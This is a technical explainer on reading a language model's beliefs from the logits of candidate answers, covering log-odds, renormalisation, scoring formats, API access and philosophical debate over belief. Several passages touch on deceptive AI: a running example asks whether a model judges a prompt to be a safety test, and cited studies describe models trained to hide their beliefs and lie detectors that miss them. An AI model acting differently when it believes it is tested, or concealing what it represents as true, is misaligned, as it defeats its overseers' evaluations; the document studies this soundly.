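# Reading a language model's beliefs from the next-token logits of candidate answers

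## How the measurement works

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A chatbot writes its reply by repeatedly picking a token based on these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. To find out what a model believes about a prompt, such as whether a statement in it is correct or whether it comes from a safety test rather than a customer, a researcher can ask the model and read its reply. Alternatively, the researcher can ask the question and compare the scores (logits) that the network gives to a few chosen answers, such as "Yes" and "No", at the point where the reply would begin. This takes very little computation, involves no random sampling, and gives a number on a continuous scale instead of a single word.

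### From a prompt to log-odds

A program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its layers update these vectors using information from earlier positions. The network predicts the next token from the vector $h$ that leaves the last layer at the last position. It also stores an output vector $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. In most designs, the logit of $v$, its raw score as the next token, is the dot product $z_v = w_v \cdot h$.

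Calvin University's teaching notebook *Logits in Causal Language Models* illustrates the steps with GPT-2, a small early model with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The phrase "This weekend I plan to" is five tokens long, and the model returns a grid of 5 by 50,257 logits because it predicts the next token at every position in the input. The last row holds the logits for the token that would follow the whole phrase. Converted to probabilities, they give "go" 5.8%, "take" 5.3% and "attend" 3.9%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. After "To be or not to", the model gives "be" a probability of 96.4%.

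The function that turns logits into probabilities is the softmax. For a vocabulary $V$,

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. Adding the same number to every logit in the vocabulary multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and a logit of 12 can't be interpreted without the others.

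Take two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$. Their probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when one divides them:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{e^{z_a}}{e^{z_b}} = e^{z_a - z_b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b$$

Given that the next token is either $a$ or $b$, the odds of $a$ against $b$ are $p_a/p_b$. The logit difference is exactly the logarithm of these odds, called the log-odds, and the logits of the other fifty thousand tokens don't affect it. A difference of 0 means even odds, 1 means about 2.7 to 1, and 4.6 means about 100 to 1.

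Chat services usually divide the logits by a "temperature" before sampling a reply. This divides every logit difference by the same number, so the readout should use the raw logits. *JET* (Ding, 2026), a system that chooses among fixed answers by their likelihood, scores candidates without applying a temperature or filtering out unlikely tokens.

### Candidate mass and renormalisation

Suppose the prompt is "Is this message a test or a real request? Answer:" and, ignoring all other tokens, the next-token logits are 14 for "The", 12 for "test" and 11 for "real". As shown above, subtracting 14 from each logit doesn't change the probabilities, and it makes the exponentials easier to compute.

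| Next token | Logit | $e^{z-14}$ | Probability | Renormalised over "test" and "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 14 | 1.000 | 0.84 | |
| test | 12 | 0.135 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| real | 11 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

The two candidates together hold 0.16 of the distribution (0.114 plus 0.042, before rounding). That share is the candidate mass, $m$. To renormalise is to divide each candidate's probability by $m$ so that the candidates alone sum to 1. With two candidates the result depends on nothing but the logit difference:

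$$q_a = \frac{p_a}{p_a + p_b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_a - z_b)}}$$

Here the difference is 1, and $q_{\text{test}}$ comes out at 0.73.

The model puts 84% of its next-token probability on "The", which could begin either "The message looks like a test" or "The request is real". If every reply beginning with "The" went on to call the message real, the model would answer "test" 11% of the time, and if they all went on to call it a test, it would do so 96% of the time. The logits at this position are compatible with any rate in between. Renormalising leaves out the probability on "The", so a reader given only the resulting 0.73 would see a moderate lean towards "test" and couldn't tell how wide the range is.

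The mass and the difference can also change independently. Adding 3 to the logits of both candidates, making them 15 and 14, while leaving "The" at 14 raises the mass from 0.16 to 0.79. Subtracting 5 from the original values instead lowers the mass to about 0.001. In both cases the difference remains 1 and the renormalised figure remains 0.73. In general, adding a constant $c$ to every candidate's logit multiplies $m/(1-m)$ by $e^c$ and leaves the ratios among the candidates' probabilities unchanged. A reader therefore needs both the mass and the difference, because two prompts can give the same logit difference even though "test" or "real" is a likely next word after one and very unlikely after the other.

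Ding gives a similar case in which likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.02 become 0.75 and 0.25, and warns that the renormalised values are relative to the answers supplied. Adding a third candidate, "unsure", to the example above, also with a logit of 12, would lower the renormalised value for "test" from 0.73 to 0.42 but leave its logit difference from "real" at 1. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) call the renormalised value "conditional answer probability" and the raw one "answer probability".

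### Scoring a label or a whole answer

One-word answers make for a simple readout. Many answers run to several tokens, and researchers have two ways of dealing with that.

In label scoring the prompt lists the options under letters, and the researcher compares only the letters. If $x$ is the prompt, options included, and $L_i$ is the label of option $i$, the score is

$$s_i = \log P(L_i \mid x)$$

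and the option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Each label is normally a single token, so everything in the preceding pages about logit differences and mass applies directly.

String scoring compares the full texts of the answers. For an answer $a_i$ made of $n_i$ tokens,

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \log P(a_{i,j} \mid x, a_{i,1}, \ldots, a_{i,j-1})$$

Each term is the log-probability of one token of the answer given the prompt and the part of the answer before it. By the chain rule of probability, the sum is the log of the probability that text sampled from the model would continue with exactly this string. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation. The evaluator appends the answer to the prompt, drops the answer's last token, and runs the network once. The last $n_i$ rows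 of logits are the predictions for the answer's tokens. The evaluator applies the softmax to each of these rows, takes the logarithm of the probability it gives to the answer's actual next token, and adds up the results. At worst this takes one run per answer. A single-token answer needs no extra run, since its logit is already in the row that predicts the first token of any other answer.

With string scoring, the prompt doesn't have to list the options. When it doesn't, evaluators call it a cloze format, after the fill-in-the-blank test. Qian and colleagues also describe a hybrid, in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the researcher scores the full text of each.

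Summed scores have a well-known defect: every additional token lowers them. Suppose "test" has a log-probability of −2.3, and the three tokens of "a real request" have −1.0, −0.9 and −0.8. The sums are −2.3 and −2.7, so "test" wins. Averaged per token, the scores are −2.3 and −0.9, and "a real request" wins easily. The length-averaged score is

$$\bar{S}_i = \frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

and its exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025), in *HEAD-QA v2*, used it to pick answers to Spanish medical examination questions, where the options differ a good deal in length.

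Averaging over tokens makes the score depend on the tokenizer, as *Multiple Choice Normalization* points out. It was published by EleutherAI, a research group that maintains widely used evaluation software. Two models could assign identical probabilities to every string and still get different averages, because their tokenizers split the strings into different numbers of tokens. Dividing by the length in characters or bytes avoids this. Another variant subtracts the log-probability that the answer has without the question, for instance after only the word "Answer:", so that the score measures how much the question raised it. This corrects for answers that are likely whatever the question is. GPT-3's developers used this variant on only three benchmarks, and the only justification EleutherAI could find was that it improved the results. *OLMES* (Gu et al., 2024), a proposed standard for evaluations,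 observes that label scoring requires no choice of normalization, because the score is just the log-probability of the letter.

Any of these corrections may be reasonable for choosing the top candidate. They are less suitable for measuring a degree of belief, because only the plain sum is the logarithm of a probability. The difference between two length-averaged scores is not a log-odds, and applying a softmax to such scores gives numbers that sum to 1 but are not probabilities the model assigns to anything. Qian and colleagues note that subtracting the unconditional score can even produce an "answer probability" above 1. Single-token candidates avoid these problems, so they are preferable where the question allows them.

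Which format works depends heavily on the model. Biderman and colleagues scored several models both ways on the harder portion of ARC, a set of science questions mostly with four options. Falcon-7B got 40.2% right by string scoring and 25.9% by label scoring, about what guessing would give. Mixtral-8x7B got 56.7% by string scoring and 81.3% by label scoring. Label scoring alone would have suggested that Falcon knew almost none of the answers. It probably did badly because label scoring, unlike string scoring, requires the model to link each answer to its letter, and a model can be bad at that for reasons unrelated to the subject matter. Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern on 14 Norwegian and 10 Finnish multiple-choice tasks that they had in both formats. String scoring in the cloze format was more informative for tracking the progress of models with 2 billion parameters, and label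 scoring became increasingly competitive in models with 7 billion or more.

### Base models, chat models and where to take the reading

A base model has been trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers make an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots, by training a base model further on instructions paired with good responses, and often on human ratings of its replies.

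Comparing next-token scores began as a method for evaluating base models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) recall in *Look at the Text* that models like GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that evaluators could make little sense of their output, but could always rank the log-probabilities of the options. Biderman and colleagues still recommend the method for base models and for small or weak ones, which may give the right answer a high probability without being able to write a usable reply.

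In a base model the reading position is simply the end of the prompt, typically right after "Answer:". Spaces need some care. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so the token to look up is often "test" with a leading space, and a prompt that ends in a stray space puts the model in a position it rarely met in training. EleutherAI's software moves such spaces from the end of the prompt to the start of each answer, according to Biderman and colleagues. (Researchers can also add up the probabilities of several spellings of one answer.)

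An instruction-tuned model takes a conversation as a single sequence of tokens in a fixed format called the chat template. Special markers show where the system instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin and end. The measurement should use the logits at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because the next token is the first token of the reply. The Llama 3.1 template that Correa-Guillén and colleagues print ends with this marker. A few tokens earlier, at the last word of the user's question, the logits predict the next token of the user's message, usually the marker that closes it. A script written for base models will use those earlier logits unless someone adapts it, and it will still return a result without signalling the mistake.

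Logits read at the first token of the response can miss the answer, because some models write something before it. Wang and colleagues told their models to give only a single letter, but the Llama 2 chat models began with a token for a space, and Gemma mostly wrote "Answer:" before the letter. The researchers therefore also took readings at the second token for Llama 2 and at the third for Gemma. An experimenter can avoid this problem by writing "Answer:" into the assistant's turn and reading the logits for the next token. The model is then continuing an opening that someone else chose, so its answer may differ from what it would have written unaided.

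### From cloze tests to evaluation software

*Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, traces the idea of testing knowledge with a missing word to the cloze test that Taylor described in 1953. Petroni and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), using a test set called LAMA. They turned facts from databases into sentences with one token missing, and checked how highly each model ranked the true token against every other word in a fixed candidate vocabulary. They assumed that a model which ranks the true tokens higher has more factual knowledge. Comparing the logits of two candidate answers is the same method with two candidates instead of thousands.

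*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the GPT-3 paper, extended this method to multiple-choice questions, including tasks that ask for a choice between possible completions of a text. As Biderman and colleagues formalise the rule, the chosen answer is the string with the highest log-probability given the prompt, divided in most tasks by its number of tokens. The paper put the ARC questions in cloze format. MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects published by other researchers the same year, instead listed the options under the letters A to D and compared the probabilities of the letters. Both conventions have been used since.

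Letter and cloze scoring are both now standard settings in evaluation software. In EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a multiple-choice task computes a log-probability for each answer, and a user can switch between letters and cloze by changing one setting, according to EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture*. EleutherAI's *Scoring and Metrics* says these tasks report two accuracies by default, "acc" from the summed scores and "acc_norm" from length-normalised ones. The definition of "acc_norm" has changed. Biderman and colleagues describe it as dividing by bytes, while the code that EleutherAI now documents divides by characters and has a separate "acc_bytes". The two counts are the same for plain English text, but an accented or Chinese character takes up several bytes, so old and new figures for other languages may not be comparable. Hugging Face's Lighteval, a rival package,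 also bases its multiple-choice accuracy on log-likelihoods, and Hugging Face's *Metric List* recommends normalising by length.

### Who can still see the numbers

Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, so a researcher can read every logit at every position, but the values are not perfectly reproducible. Ding ran the same model on 14,042 MMLU questions, using one type of graphics card and two software backends, and the top choice changed on 328 of them. Small rounding differences are enough to change the answer when two candidates have nearly equal logits.

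Closed models are reachable only through a provider's API, the interface that other programs call, which gives at best partial access to log-probabilities. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues cited Anthropic as a provider whose API returned no log-probabilities and OpenAI as one that restricted them. In the thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* on Google's developer forum, someone told a user of Gemini 2.0 Flash that the log-probability option did not yet work through the endpoint that imitates OpenAI's interface. The reply did not concern Gemini's own interface.

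OpenAI returns log-probabilities for some models. Its tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023, since archived) gave a limit of five candidates per position. The limit later rose to 20, and a forum user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed a working request for 20 on GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI's *Create a model response* documents the current interface, in which developers have to request log-probabilities explicitly. Each token of the reply then comes with its log-probability and a list of the most likely alternatives.

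The method mostly can't be used on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. An August 2025 copy of Microsoft's Azure documentation lists log-probabilities among the features these models lack. OpenAI's API can return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which users quote in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. The same users did get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, where developers can switch reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned five candidates. GPT-5.2 and 5.4 failed with a server error when users requested more than one, though a later post reports 20 from GPT-5.4.

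This measurement has become harder to take on closed models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" for that model, with no way to turn reasoning off. The vendor EvoLink reports on its blog that Astra rejects requests for log-probabilities, though this is weaker evidence than OpenAI's documentation would be. GPT-6.1 Sol also lacks a "none" setting for reasoning, but GPT-6.1 Terra has one, according to OpenAI, so Terra is more likely than Sol to allow the measurement. Researchers can therefore apply the method fully to open-weight models but only partly to the most capable closed ones.

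When a provider returns only a short list of tokens, the list limits what one can compute. In OpenAI's tutorial, GPT-4o mini sorts a headline about a tennis champion who plays in a symphony orchestra into one of four categories. The API returns the two most likely tokens, "Art" and "Sports", with log probabilities of −0.028 and −4.278. The difference is 4.25, or odds of about 70 to 1, and seeing more tokens would not make that figure more exact. "Technology" and "Politics" are missing from the list, so one can infer only that each is less likely than "Sports", which has a probability of 1.39%, and that they share the remaining 1.38% with every other token in the vocabulary. If a question has two candidate answers and one is missing from the list, the researcher has only a lower bound on how far apart they are.

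## What a next-token probability has to do with belief

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 after a question, a researcher might report that "Yes" is the likely next word, that the model would answer yes, or that the model is 90% sure the answer is yes. Only the first claim follows directly from the measurement, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether there is a good argument for the other two.

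### Three quantities behind one number

The text probability of a word is the probability that it comes next. Words have text probabilities even in text where nothing is true or false. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared Pythia, a family of open base models, with people who had supplied the next word of 3,085 unfinished sentences. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's top answers included "hive", "swarm" and "wasp". No answer is the correct one, so the probabilities here don't measure a belief. The best-fitting model's probabilities correlated with how often people gave each word (0.49), but a word that three in four people had written typically got a probability of only about 0.25, so text probabilities can be well off even as forecasts of what people write.

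The assertion probability of a proposition is the probability that the model's reply will assert it. A chat model asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia might give "Yes" a probability of 0.60 as the first token of its reply, "Canberra" 0.25 and "Correct" 0.10. If every reply that starts with one of these tokens affirms that Canberra is the capital, the assertion probability is at least 0.95, although the text probability of "Yes" is 0.60.

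Credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. It can differ from both of the other quantities. Someone who is 70% sure that a shop is open and must answer in one word will probably say "yes" every time, not seven times out of ten.

Training gives some reason to expect the three to line up. During training, a base model incurs a penalty of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Say that "Yes" follows a certain kind of question in a fraction $f$ of the training texts and "No" follows in the rest. A model that always gives "Yes" the probability $q$ has an average penalty of

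$$-f \log q - (1-f)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = f$. The model does best by matching the frequency. Penalties with this property are strictly proper scoring rules, and experimenters use such rules to get honest probabilities out of people. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object that a language model can't receive the payments and may not care about money. Training does something similar without money, but what it rewards is forecasting text.

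The frequency of "Yes" depends on the writers as well as on the facts. Let $c$ be the probability that a proposition $p$ is true, given everything the model has to go on. Let $t$ be the chance that the writer answers "Yes" if $p$ is true, and $u$ the chance that the writer answers "Yes" if $p$ is false. An ideal predictor would then give

$$P(\text{Yes}) = ct + (1-c)u = u + c(t-u)$$

For a careful and well-informed writer, $t$ is near 1 and $u$ is near 0, so the text probability is close to $c$. For a less reliable writer, with $t = 0.9$ and $u = 0.2$, the text probability is 0.89 when $c$ is 0.99 and 0.55 when $c$ is 0.5. If the writer would answer the same way whatever the facts, $t$ equals $u$, so $c$ drops out of the formula and the probability of "Yes" carries no information about $p$. Real models only approximate this predictor, but the formula helps show where the readout can go wrong.

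Further training on human ratings changes the incentive. If raters reward correct answers and $c$ is 0.7, a model that always answers "Yes" earns the reward 70% of the time. A model that answers "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" otherwise earns it only 58% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$). This training therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 1, and that probability then reflects a policy about what to say more than a credence.

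### The inference in premises

The argument from the measurement to a belief runs roughly as follows.

1. After a question about whether $p$ is true, the model favours "Yes" over "No".
2. "Yes" at that position would assert $p$.
3. What the model would assert reflects an internal state that represents $p$ as true.
4. So the model believes $p$, to the degree that it favours "Yes".

Researchers can measure whether a model favours "Yes", but the result can mislead. The model may favour "Yes" whatever the question, or may put nearly all its probability on tokens outside the candidate set. Researchers can check for the first problem by trying other questions and for the second by reporting the total probability of the candidate answers. The remaining steps in inferring a belief concern what a token means and what happens inside the network, and they are much harder to check.

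### Whether "Yes" asserts the proposition

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's "Yes" asserts nothing. They hold that words get their literal meaning partly from certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kind. A researcher could accept this and still read beliefs from the logits, just as tree rings carry information about a tree's age without anyone intending them to. But the researcher would have to show that "Yes" varies with how the model represents $p$, rather than rely on the word's ordinary meaning.

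Even if "belief" has its usual meaning, there is a more practical problem. A model continues all kinds of text, and the next word may come from someone in the text whose view differs from the facts given there.

Psychologists use such stories to test whether people can track what others believe. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave them to 41 open-weight models from five families, the largest with about 32 billion parameters. In each story, a character puts an object in one place, such as a box, and a second character moves it to another, such as a basket. The first character either sees the move or is absent. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, for 192 passages, and varied which place the story mentioned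 first and which it mentioned last. For each passage, they computed the logit difference between the old location and the new one ("box" minus "basket").

If John did not see the book being moved, the right completion is "box", where the book was before. Of the 41 models, 14 shifted significantly in the right direction depending on whether the character had seen the move. The best models favoured the right location in 74.5% of passages, compared with 82.7% for the 613 human participants and 56.4% for the average model. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

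The successes matter more than the failures for the inference to belief. A model that handles the story correctly will favour "box" when John has missed the move, and a researcher who took this as the model's view of where the book is would be wrong, because the logit difference predicts what John will do. A preference for "basket" is no easier to interpret, since the model may have lost track of John or favoured the last place mentioned. Trott and colleagues caution that models might solve such tasks using shortcuts learned from similar stories.

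Models also leaned more towards the outdated location after "thinks" than after "looks for". People did too, and the size of their shift was near the middle of the models' range. The researchers suggest that "thinks" often introduces doubtful or false claims, and that a model could learn this from text alone. If so, asking about "what the user thinks" could lower the probability of a statement without changing how the model represents the facts. The obvious remedy is to ask where the book really is.

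A prompt can imply a different speaker without telling a story. Suppose it consists of posts by someone who insists that the Earth is flat, followed by "So is the Earth round? Answer:". A good predictor should now give "No" a high probability, because the text comes from someone who is mistaken. In the formula above, $t$ and $u$ might both be 0.05 for this writer, which puts "Yes" at 0.05 even if $c$ is 0.999.

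Looking inside the network doesn't automatically avoid this problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Many failed to identify the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character prompt. The models may still have represented the truth in a way these probes missed.

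The best way to handle all these cases is to write a prompt in which the assistant is the speaker and the question is direct. Developers train the assistant to answer accurately, which should make $t$ high and $u$ low. The assistant is also a character, but it is the one whose views most researchers want to know, because it talks to users and carries out their tasks. Even with a direct question, the rest of the prompt still influences the answer. For example, the assistant may repeat a mistake that the user has spent three pages defending.

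### Whether the answer reflects a representation of truth

The best-known objection to inferring an internal state from a model's assertion comes from Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*. A model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". People see a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and a line of a nursery rhyme, but according to Shanahan the model is finding words that are likely to follow in all three cases. He argues that knowing that "Burundi" probably comes after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and that confusing the two is a category mistake. The nursery rhyme shows the difference, because saying that somebody knows "that twinkle twinkle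 little" makes no sense, even if they know which word is likely to come next.

He makes this argument about the bare model, the function from text to next-token probabilities, which is exactly what a logit readout measures.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, think that arguments of this kind rest on a philosophical mistake, which their later paper describes as inferring how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still track the truth about many things because doing so helps. A network trained to predict text might come to represent whether statements are true for a similar reason. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just", since one could equally call the network a mere number cruncher. They accept that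 its training objective is a good reason to prefer "next-token predictor", but argue that similar reasoning supports even richer descriptions.

Shanahan claimed that whatever mechanisms a bare model uses cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. I think the evolutionary comparison is a strong enough objection to "cannot" to reject that claim.

But it establishes only that a model could represent truth. Experiments are needed to find out whether any particular model does, as Levinstein and Herrmann agree.

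In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies that he ever meant to reduce models to "just" predictors. He thinks the word "belief" suits some systems more than others. He considers it misleading for the bare model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, but acceptable as loose talk about a chatbot. The word becomes more apt for systems that can look at images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot, because they can find something out and change what they do. A simple chatbot can't check whether a pot on the stove is full of water. On this view, the logit readout applies to the component for which the word "belief" is least apt, although the same component produces the larger system's words and actions.

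Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal representation deserves the name of belief. All four come in degrees.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. True beliefs are supposed to explain why a model performs well, so there would be little point in calling a representation a belief if it is usually wrong and makes no difference to performance. The two philosophers compare this to interpreting a stranger's language, where one starts with simple topics, such as whether it is raining, and leaves harder ones, such as monetary policy, for later. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. A representation of one of those properties would pass the same test.

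Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and probability, at least approximately. It should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and its results for statements built with "and" or "not" should be consistent with its results for the simpler statements inside them. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence is not enough by itself, because a description of an imaginary world can be as consistent as a true description of ours.

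Uniformity requires a single decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is partly for the researcher's convenience. They would grant that a model that tracked truth differently in different subjects had beliefs in some sense, but a method that worked on one subject could not be relied on to read the model's beliefs about a new one.

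The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. In the paper's example, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. A researcher alters the activations that seem to represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was relying on those activations. General tests of use are hard to design because behaviour depends on aims as well as beliefs. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from knowing the truth but would say different things.

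A researcher can test a logit difference for accuracy by asking questions with settled answers, for coherence by rewording them, and for uniformity by changing the subject. Use is harder to show, because the network computes its logits at the end, and they affect the rest of the reply only through the token that the program picks. A logit difference is therefore at best an effect of a belief, and the belief would have to lie earlier in the computation.

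Other causes can produce the same effect. Shanahan imagines a divisive politician, Boris Frump, whom a base model might either compliment or insult. After training on ratings from people who prefer neutrality, the model calls him "a well-known politician". The raters' preferences changed the probabilities, though nothing about Frump changed. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested a more extreme case, using 13 models trained to hide what they believe. A lie detector based on log-probabilities did much worse on them than on models merely prompted to lie. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that asking models whether their own statements were truthful worked fairly well even for lies they had been trained to tell, with an average AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's answer can therefore differ from what it represents as true, and asking a different question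 may recover part of what the answer concealed.

### From favouring "Yes" to a degree of belief

Even if the model represents $p$ as true and "Yes" is a sincere answer, a probability of 0.8 on "Yes" need not be a credence of 0.8 in $p$.

A coin flip shows how easy it is to read a logit difference as a belief about the wrong proposition. After "I flipped a fair coin and it landed on", a model should give "heads" and "tails" equal probability, for a logit difference of 0, even if it is certain of every fact in the prompt, including that the coin is fair. The even split is the correct forecast of one flip, so it is not a sign that the model is unsure about the coin. A question about whether the number of stars in the galaxy is even could also give a difference of 0, but because the model doesn't know the answer. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the difference should be about 0.85, again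 with no doubt about the coin. To find out whether the model believes the coin is fair, a researcher has to ask it about fairness directly.

Probability can also spread over several true answers. After "One prime number below ten is", a model might divide its probability among 2, 3, 5 and 7. If the split were even, each would get at most a quarter, even if the model were certain that all four are prime.

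Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, look for a rule that converts output probabilities into credences. In their view, the basic problem is that probabilities attach to tokens, while credences attach to propositions. The simplest rule sets the credence in $p$ equal to the probability of "Yes" after a question about $p$. It fails because "sure" and "absolutely" would also affirm $p$. Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens solves that, but some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no don't sum to 1.

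The next rule renormalises over the affirmative and negative tokens, as in the previous section, but includes synonyms. Keeling and Street reject it too, because it discards "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which express attitudes to $p$ just as "Yes" does. There is also no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably", since the word and its probability express confidence on separate scales. Finally, "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can give different numbers, so anyone who uses only one of them has to justify ignoring the other.

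These objections are strong reasons not to treat the probability as identical to a credence, but weaker reasons not to treat it as evidence of one. We can use the height of a column of mercury to measure temperature because it rises with temperature and can be calibrated. A readout could be useful in the same way if a larger logit difference went with a higher credence for questions in a fixed format. The problem of "probably" also shrinks when the candidate mass is high. At a mass of 0.98, the result shifts by at most 0.02 however one divides the remaining probability between yes and no. Different wordings remain a problem, and the best a researcher can do is try several and report the spread.

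Keeling and Street also ask whether the probabilities are arbitrary, since users can change them by adjusting the temperature. They answer that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is a principled choice. That choice is consistent with reading raw logits.

Keeling and Street think that researchers who speak of a model's confidence generally mean it literally. Researchers want models to report their own uncertainty honestly, and well-calibrated numbers wouldn't be enough to show this, because a model could produce them by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. If a probe can predict from a model's activations whether statements are true, the activations contain that information, but not necessarily as a degree of confidence. Even if models do have credences, current methods might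 fail to measure them.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Some philosophers would say that belief doesn't require such an inner state. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to speak, act and reason as if it were true. Interpretationists hold that a creature or system has the beliefs that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. Donald Davidson and David Lewis, on whom Herrmann and Levinstein draw, both argued that an interpreter has to begin with some charity, which for Davidson means assuming that most of the subject's beliefs are true. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the related strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent.

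The case for treating the readout as a measure of belief is most direct if beliefs are dispositions. The probability of "Yes" is a disposition to say "Yes" in a particular context, and the logits give it exactly. But a belief involves many dispositions. Someone who says the ice is safe but refuses to step on it doesn't straightforwardly believe that it is safe. Similarly, a model that favours "test" when asked whether a prompt is a test, but then handles the prompt exactly as it would a real request, has shown only some of the dispositions that the belief would involve.

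An interpretationist would likewise want many readings, along with other behaviour, and would expect the readings to respond sensibly to evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found in *From Evidence to Belief* that models' confidence rises when they are given true evidence but does not reliably fall when they are given conflicting evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone could settle what a model believes, because models did little except produce text. Systems that browse the web and run code give an interpreter more behaviour to examine.

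Economists have a stricter version of the behavioural approach, in which an agent's credences are whatever probabilities make sense of its choices. Keeling and Street point out that researchers who read token probabilities aren't doing this, since they don't derive the numbers from choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test that does use choices. A model states a probability for some unknown fact and also makes a decision that depends on it. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, it should contain all the information about the fact that the model used to decide, so adding the decision shouldn't help predict the fact. The researchers check this by training one predictor on the stated probability and another on the stated probability plus the decision, then comparing the two. The paper tests probabilities stated in words, but a researcher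 could test a logit readout the same way. If adding the decision improved the prediction, the model would have acted on information that the readout had missed.

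## Choosing the tokens that count as an answer

A logit difference compares two tokens, but most answers can begin with any of several, such as "Yes", "yes" or "Correct" for an affirmative answer. The result therefore depends on which spellings and synonyms the researcher counts.

### How a synonym can change the winner

Suppose a researcher asks "What does an accountant use to run a spreadsheet?" and scores two options, "computer" and "calculator", without listing them in the prompt. The model gives "calculator" a probability of 0.30, "computer" 0.24 and "PC" 0.22, and the other 0.24 goes to unrelated words. Of the two scored options, "calculator" is ahead by a logit difference of 0.22. Yet the model would name a computer 46% of the time and a calculator only 30%. If the researcher adds the probability of "PC" to that of "computer", the computer is ahead by 0.43.

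Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the correct option is "whirlpool bath". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", a more common word for nearly the same thing. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so the wrong option "puddle" may score higher. They also report that GPT-3 correctly preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but preferred "Canada" when they rewrote the right answer as "U.S. of A."

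The size of the error is easy to work out. Let $f_a$ be the fraction of answer $a$'s total probability that falls on the form the researcher scores, and $f_b$ the same fraction for answer $b$. Then

$$z_a - z_b = \log\frac{P(\text{answer } a)}{P(\text{answer } b)} + \log\frac{f_a}{f_b}$$

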